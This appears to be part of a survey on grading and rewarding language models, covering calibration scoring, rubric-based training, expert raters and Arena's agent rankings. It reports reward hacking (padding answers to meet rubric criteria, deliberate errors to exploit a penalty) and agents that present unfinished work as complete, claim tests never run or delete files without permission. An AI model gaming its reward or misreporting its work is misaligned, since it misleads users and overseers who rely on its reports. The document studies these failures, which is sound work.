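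Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One guesses and gets about 70 right and 30 wrong. The other admits when it doesn't know, and gets 60 right and none wrong. The guesser ranks higher on a leaderboard that shows only accuracy. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth can give partial credit.

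They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. (For 75%, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work, argues that the main benchmarks need to change, because a few extra tests of uncertainty would not outweigh them.

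This argument shows what the grading rewards, but not how much of models' guessing results from that grading. According to a later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), learning to predict text already leads to errors on facts that appear rarely in the training data, even if the data contain no mistakes. Better grading could encourage a model to admit uncertainty about these facts, but it would not supply the missing information.

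### Scoring stated confidence

Instead of setting a threshold, a developer can have the model state a probability and score that number. The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, uses a squared penalty. Let q be the stated confidence and a be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The cost is (q − a)². If the answer has probability p of being right, the average cost is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

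The last term doesn't depend on q, so the average penalty is lowest when q = p. With a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an average penalty of 0.24. Overstating confidence at 100% raises it to 0.40, and understating it at 50% raises it to 0.25.

A model that trains only on this penalty can exploit it. If it gives an answer that is certainly wrong and states 0% confidence, the cost is zero. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods of this kind could encourage deliberate errors, and they added the ordinary reward for correctness:

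reward = a − (q − a)²

When a model states its true probability p of being right, its average reward is p − p × (1 − p) = p². An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36, one with a 90% chance earns 0.81, and a deliberately wrong answer earns 0. The best strategy is therefore to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability.

A penalty that rewards honest confidence can still make a deliberate error score higher than an honest answer. The logarithmic penalty, the same formula that trains reward models on votes, can do this because it has no upper limit. With it, an honest answer that has a 60% chance of being right earns 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, while a deliberate error with 0% confidence earns 0.

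Damani and colleagues compared their reward with the right-or-wrong reward in the HotpotQA experiment. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. This average is the calibration error, and 0 is a perfect score.

| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other sets | Calibration error on six other sets |
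|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right or wrong, with squared penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward was correct 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same error it would have if it stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The squared penalty almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

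The new reward also came with instructions to analyze uncertainty before stating a number, so the researchers tested the two changes separately. The calibration error was 0.34 with the instructions alone and 0.09 with the new reward but no analysis at test time. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward.

The calibration error on unfamiliar questions was much larger, at 0.21. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. A developer who only needs confidence scores for familiar tasks could leave the model unchanged and train a second one to predict whether the first model's answers are right. This approach had a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA, but it requires running two large models.

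The finding that right-or-wrong rewards lead to overconfidence has influenced later work. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes guessing as a key limitation of such rewards. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), on models that choose among fixed options, avoids them because they would probably cause overconfidence. When the correct option is already known, it applies a scoring rule directly instead of using reinforcement learning, which gives the same best result with less random noise.

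Leng and colleagues found that reward models prefer answers stated with high confidence. A scoring rule also works against this preference. With the squared penalty, high confidence improves the expected score only if the answer is likely to be right.

### Coverage, checker errors and loopholes

A scoring rule can only be used on tasks where there is a way to check whether the answer was right. Instruction checks have a similar limit. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) explains that FollowBench, a test that includes requirements about style and situation, uses a language model as the grader because code can't check many of them. None of these checks can measure qualities such as whether a wedding toast is moving.

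An automatic check's errors matter most on hard questions. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones. If half of a model's answers are right, 86% of the accepted answers are right. If only 5% are right, three-quarters of the accepted answers are wrong, and training makes those wrong answers more likely. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* cites earlier research showing that rejecting a good answer usually does less damage than accepting a bad one.

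Developers therefore need to test the checker as well as the model. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) introduces 820 examples for this purpose, each labeled for whether the answer meets every constraint in its instruction. The researchers first tried an older dataset that marks the better of two answers, but found it unreliable because the preferred answer does not necessarily follow the instruction.

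Loopholes can remain even if the checker makes no mistakes. The program that counted keywords in the flower-shop answer worked correctly, but it tested only part of what the user wanted. In several of these experiments, researchers closed such loopholes by having a model judge the whole answer, but that can bring back a preference for length or a confident tone. A second check of the content is safer when one is available. The correct answer to the flower-shop question is known to be a price cut of 19.6 yuan, and comparing the response with that number would have shown that repeating keywords didn't answer the question.

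## Checks by people: rubrics, aided raters and later outcomes

The flower-shop problem has a known answer, but no program can settle whether a reply to a worried patient gives sound advice, or whether a business plan will work. A person or a language model has to judge such answers. To make these judgments depend less on appearance, developers can ask experts to write down what a good answer needs, help raters check claims, or wait until the consequences are known.

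### How a rubric works

To write a rubric, an expert lists the criteria for a particular prompt and assigns points to each. A language model then checks answers against the list. HealthBench, a test that Arora, Wei and colleagues published in 2025, uses this method on 5,000 medical conversations. Physicians wrote the criteria for each conversation, including ones for factual accuracy, safety and communication.

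The expert does the work once, and the model can then grade any number of answers. Developers can therefore also use the score as a training reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues calculate it as

reward = (points for desirable criteria met + points for undesirable criteria avoided) / all points

Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 5 for asking when the pain began, and 5 for not recommending rest and a painkiller. An answer that only says to call an ambulance loses the 5 points for asking when the pain began, so it scores 15/20, or 0.75. Adding bold headings wouldn't change the score, and the developer can see which criterion the answer missed. A preference vote doesn't show this, so the MOOVE researchers had to collect separate safety scores from their clinicians.

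Language models can apply such criteria about as consistently as people do. Mahmoud and colleagues compared three leading models with human graders in medicine and science. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement on which criteria an answer met, the models scored 79 to 81, similar to published figures for agreement between two people. The number of points each criterion is worth also seems to have little effect on rankings. In *DistressBench* (2026), a rubric-based test of how models respond to people in crisis, giving every criterion the same weight moved no model by more than two places in the ranking.

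### When the rubric score rises and the answers get worse

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 12,519 medical prompts, using rubrics that other researchers had generated automatically from reference answers. Three leading models from different companies then compared the original model's answers with those of the version trained using the stronger of two judges. They preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they weren't.

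The judges also rated five qualities on a scale from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The likely reason is that the criteria mostly rewarded answers for including things. The researchers had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that an answer can meet by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require the judge to verify a claim, or the answer to leave something out, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the others.

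If these shares apply to the points as well as to the criteria, the "containing" criteria added about 13 percentage points to the reward. Failing all the other criteria would have lowered it by only about 4, so the model could have stopped avoiding errors altogether and still gained about 9 points.

A rubric of this kind also rewards guessing. Suppose an extra item has a 20% chance of matching a criterion worth 5 points. Adding it raises the score by 1 point on average, and the answer loses no points if the item is irrelevant or false, unless another criterion happens to exclude it. Rubric writers can list what an answer should mention much more easily than they can foresee every wrong thing it might say. The trained model's answers did become much longer, with more factual claims and more incorrect ones.

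These results don't prove that the imbalance caused the decline, because the researchers did not train a second model on a more balanced rubric. They also ran each setting only once, and the judges without a rubric were language models, whose overall impressions can be biased. But AI judges often favor longer answers, so length bias is unlikely to explain why they preferred the shorter originals.

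Physicians' rubrics have the same tendency in a milder form. In HealthBench, "containing" criteria carry 76.1% of the weight and the others 22.5%.

### A weaker judge makes it worse

When the researchers trained the medical model with a cheaper judge, GPT-4o-mini, its answers lost about twice as much overall quality. The share of the judge's newly awarded points that all three reference models rejected rose from 39% at the first check to 65% by the end of training. The medical model's score on HealthBench peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score was still rising when training ended.

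About a third of the undeserved points were for criteria that required two things when the answer contained only one. In another fifth, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. The stronger judge made mistakes about one-seventh as often, but of the same kinds and in almost the same proportions. Splitting each two-part criterion into separate criteria would probably help with either judge.

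The researchers also found a way to tell, without a second judge, when to stop training. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely the same answers were without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns to do unprompted what the rubric asks for. In all four of their main training runs, the difference was smallest within 100 training steps of the peak in the reference models' scores. This method can't detect faults that the rubric leaves out.

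### Do rubrics reward length?

Longer answers tend to score higher on a rubric, but this alone is not evidence of bias. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74 between length and score among answers to the same question, for each of six AI judges. But this correlation didn't hold between writers. Claude Sonnet 5's answers were 2.3 times as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's, yet their average scores were almost identical, at 0.868 and 0.875. Covering more criteria takes more words, but extra words that don't cover a criterion earn no points.

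Subtracting the effect of length from scores can remove something valuable. *DistressBench*'s clinicians want an answer to give a crisis line, suggest a safety plan and ask whether the person has the means to harm themselves, all of which take space. *DistressBench* therefore reports its length-adjusted results only as a secondary check. Length was most closely related to the scores for compassionate engagement and had no relation to the scores for restraint, where an answer earns credit for what it leaves out.

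Training on rubrics doesn't always make answers longer. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), rubric-based training on health questions cut the average answer from 683 tokens to 364, while training on human-written rubrics cut it to 425. The original answers were long, so they may have contained plenty of text that earned no points.

Judges with a rubric may ignore plain padding but credit extra items that might be relevant, which would reconcile these findings. A length penalty would discourage both the padding and the extra items. But Lamparth and colleagues designed their analysis of shifting biases to cover rubric scores too, so a developer who adds a penalty should check whether answers become less accurate or more overconfident. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest giving more weight to criteria about errors and updating the rubric as the model changes, though they haven't tested either. Comparing a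 sample of answers without the rubric, as they did, would at least reveal the problem.

### Raters who can check

A rubric is of little use if the judge can't tell whether a claim is true. Surge AI describes an answer from Antidote, its expert-graded leaderboard, to a question about "repairing" dopamine receptors. The answer had numbered sections, a summary table and a citation after every claim. Experts in pharmacology and neuroscience opened the links and found real papers on unrelated subjects. A program that only checked that the cited papers existed would have passed this answer, as would a reader impressed by the number of sources.

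Tools don't have to expose every error to change the result of a vote. Suppose that raters who notice a false citation always reject the answer, while the others choose it 60% of the time because it looks better. The correct answer then wins with probability

q + (1 − q) × 0.4

where q is the share of raters who notice. If 10% notice, the correct answer wins 46% of the time and a reward model learns to favor the false one. At one in six, the two are level. If a search tool raises the share to half, the correct answer wins 70% of the time, a lead of about 0.85 logits.

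The same idea works when the judge is a model. In November 2026, Arena described Interaction-as-a-Judge, a method in which an AI agent clicks through an application to see how it behaves. Arena used the agent's verdicts as the only reward in reinforcement learning and reports a gain of 50 Arena points, which corresponds to winning about 57% of decisive votes against the original model. Training a model on checks of whether its programs work can therefore also make voters prefer its output.

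Extra material doesn't always help a judge. Peng and colleagues' fact checks scored slightly lower with web search, and Wen and colleagues' model misled raters with real quotations. Extra material is safest when it comes from a source other than the model under review, such as a search engine or a critic with a reason to find fault.

Self-preference is another reason not to use a critic or judge from the same family as the model being assessed. Arena reports that language models acting as judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. Arena has a commercial interest in this finding because its business depends on human votes, but a panel of models from several developers is an inexpensive precaution in any case.

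### Asking again when the outcome is known

Some faults become visible only later, such as the unhelpful steps in the planning experiment or the false promises of Liang and colleagues' simulated shop assistant.

A made-up example shows how much the timing of a rating can matter. Suppose a customer asks about a feature that the product listing doesn't mention and that half of such products have. Right after the chat, customers give 1 point for "yes, it has that" and 0.4 for "the listing doesn't say". With β = 0.1, training favors "yes" by about 400 to 1. If customers rate the assistant after delivery instead, a "yes" still earns 1 point if it was true but −1 if it was false. The average for "yes" falls to zero, and training favors the honest answer by 55 to 1. "Yes" now has the higher average score only when the assistant is more than 70% sure, much like the confidence thresholds that Kalai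 and colleagues propose.

Even in hindsight, people can misjudge an answer. A patient who recovers slowly may never learn that a better treatment existed. Outcomes also depend on much besides the answer. Suppose users' problems get solved 80% of the time after good advice and 60% of the time after bad advice, since many problems go away on their own or have another solution. If one model gives good advice 5 percentage points more often than another, its users succeed only 1 percentage point more often. Detecting the difference between the models reliably would take about 33,000 sessions with each, compared with about 1,600 if an expert could judge the advice directly.

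### Arena's Agent Mode

Arena has enough visitors to try this. In June 2026 it launched a ranking based on Agent Mode, where people give a model a whole job, such as building a website or analyzing a spreadsheet. The model uses tools like web search and a command line. In one week, Arena recorded 160,480 tasks in 128,244 sessions.

There is no side-by-side vote. Arena assigns a model to each session at random and records what happens. For each outcome, it estimates

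effect of a model = average outcome in its sessions − average outcome across all models

Because the assignment is random, no model gets easier jobs or more patient users than another, except by chance. The launch version averaged the effects for five signals.

| Signal | What counts in the model's favor | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on the task is "approve" | User |
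| Praise or complaint | Messages of praise outnumber complaints | User |
| Steerability | The user accepts the fix after correcting a mistake | User |
| Bash recovery | The model needs few further commands after one fails | Computer |
| Tool hallucination | The model never calls a tool that doesn't exist | Computer |

The last two are external signals, since an error message doesn't depend on how confident the model sounds. The other three depend on users' reactions, like the thumbs ratings behind GPT-4o's flattery, but these users are reacting to finished work. A user who has opened a spreadsheet knows more than one who has only read the model's promise to make it.

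Users can still approve work they haven't checked. Arena found that agents sometimes leave part of a job undone and present it as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who believes the bluff would click "approve". Even with random assignment, if people tend to leave without clicking when a job fails badly, the worst failures go uncounted, and a model with many of them looks better than it is.

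Two of the five signals were also badly designed. According to LMArena's changelog, steerability counted only what happened after a correction. A model that made ten mistakes and fixed eight would have scored 80%, while one that made two and fixed one would have scored 50%, even though its user faced far fewer mistakes. On September 30, Arena began counting every turn it could judge. Bash recovery had a similar flaw, because a model that made no errors earned no credit. The rules for spotting errors also flagged some correct tests and missed some real failures.

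On October 12, Arena replaced those rules with an AI judge and began counting failures per command, and many models' rankings changed. The new judge considers the purpose of each command, so this signal now depends on how a model interprets the evidence as well as on the evidence. Arena explained both corrections publicly and promised to publish past scores recalculated under the new definitions. But for about four months, anyone who chose a model by those two signals was using measures that could favor the more error-prone model.

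In November, Arena revised the agent ranking again. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) listed 69 models and 1,064,228 sessions on November 22, with Claude Fable 5.2 leading the next model by 107 points. If the sessions were evenly divided, each model had about 15,400. That is enough to detect a difference of about 1.5 percentage points in a typical success rate, so even a million sessions would be too few to detect the one-point difference in the example above.

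### The Alignment Index

On October 8, 2026, Arena introduced the Alignment Index, a ranking of how often agents do things their users would object to. It covers 27 models and 90,000 sessions. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, the index mainly measures actions that the user didn't ask for, statements or facts credited to the wrong source, and false claims to have finished a task, which Arena calls "deceptive completion".

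The index addresses the weakness of the "approve" button. A model's claim to have run the tests is false if the session log contains no test, whether or not the user believed it. Arena reports that newer models do better, but that even leading models have deleted files without permission and claimed checks they never performed. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers.

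Serious failures are rare, so small differences between models in this ranking may be due to chance. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examines 8,600 real coding transcripts and reports that agents severely oversold their success in 1.8% of sessions. If the rate on Arena were similar and the sessions were divided evenly among models, each model would have about 3,300 sessions and about 60 such cases. The difference between a model with a true rate of 1.5% and one with 2.0% would then usually not be statistically significant.

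Nobody can read 90,000 agent sessions by hand, so an index of this size almost certainly depends on an AI judge to find failures. Suppose the judge catches 90% of real cases of overselling and wrongly flags 1% of honest sessions. It would find about 1,460 real cases and raise about 880 false alarms, so more than a third of the sessions it flagged would be honest. False alarms might be most common for models that report their work in detail, since they make more statements that the judge can misread. People could measure the problem by reviewing a random sample of flagged and unflagged sessions for each model.

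### Antidote and expert hindsight

Surge AI offers Antidote as an alternative to Arena's votes. Its graders are lawyers, doctors, engineers and other specialists who judge answers in their own fields. They read each answer in full, follow its citations and run its code, which may take hours. One user, who worked in Latham, New York, asked for nearby towns suitable for kayaking. A grader who lived in the area found that most of the restaurants in one answer didn't exist.

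Each grader's prompt is a question they once asked about a real problem, and they often know how it turned out. This can be a strong check, since an engineer who spent a day finding the cause of a crash will recognize at once whether a model has found it too.

But the grader knows only how the original problem turned out. If the model suggests a different repair that would also have worked, the engineer has no result to compare it with and may mark it down for being unfamiliar. Surge AI's slogan is that Antidote measures which answer users would still be glad of a month later, but nobody waits a month to ask them. Antidote relies instead on expert judgment, which is a well-informed forecast of the outcome and which the company describes as a way to "evaluate for the long term without waiting for it".

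Surge AI's launch post doesn't give the number of graders, the number of comparisons or how often two experts agreed. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether a lead on Antidote is larger than chance would produce. In the published examples, its graders caught errors a hurried voter would probably have missed, but Surge AI chose those examples, as it chose the ones from Arena.

### What the checks cost and who sells them

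Expert time is the main expense. According to Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, the recruiting company Mercor charges AI developers $60 to $200 an hour for doctors, lawyers and people with PhDs to grade answers, while Arena's voters get access to the models instead of pay. It takes about 630 comparisons to reliably detect a 56% to 44% preference between two models, which was the gap between first and 22nd place on Arena in late November. If each comparison took an expert an hour, comparing one pair of models would cost $38,000 to $126,000.

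Rubrics spread this cost over many models. If a physician spent half an hour on each of 5,000 rubrics, they would cost $150,000 to $500,000 at the same rates, but a developer could then grade every new model for little more than the price of running the judge. The rubrics cover only the prompts they were written for. Agent Mode covers whatever jobs its visitors bring, including ones that no benchmark designer would think of, but those visitors may differ from the staff of a hospital or law firm.

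Most of the organizations that run these checks also do business with the companies they rank. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June. According to Sacra, AI developers pay by the number of battles they order. Arena announced the Alignment Index on the same day as a $200 million investment that valued the company at $3.1 billion. IT之家 reports that Arena said in that announcement that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI in real use and that it was taking on this role.

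Arena also competes on its own rankings. It sells Max, a service that passes each request to a suitable model, and advertises Max's results in the agent ranking. It also trained an image model on 5 million of its own votes, combined with rubric scores, and reports that the model reached second place on its image ranking. Surge AI works for model developers too, and its blog promotes its part in training a model for NVIDIA. Scale AI, which ran the experiment on flawed rubrics, would benefit if customers decided they needed better rubrics.

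These interests don't make the results wrong, but they make it more important that outsiders can repeat the work. HealthBench does well by this standard. Mahmoud and colleagues, who had no part in making it, ran it on their own models and found that a rising training reward no longer meant better answers. However, publishing a rubric also lets a developer train on its criteria, and HealthBench could then no longer serve as an independent check on that developer's models.
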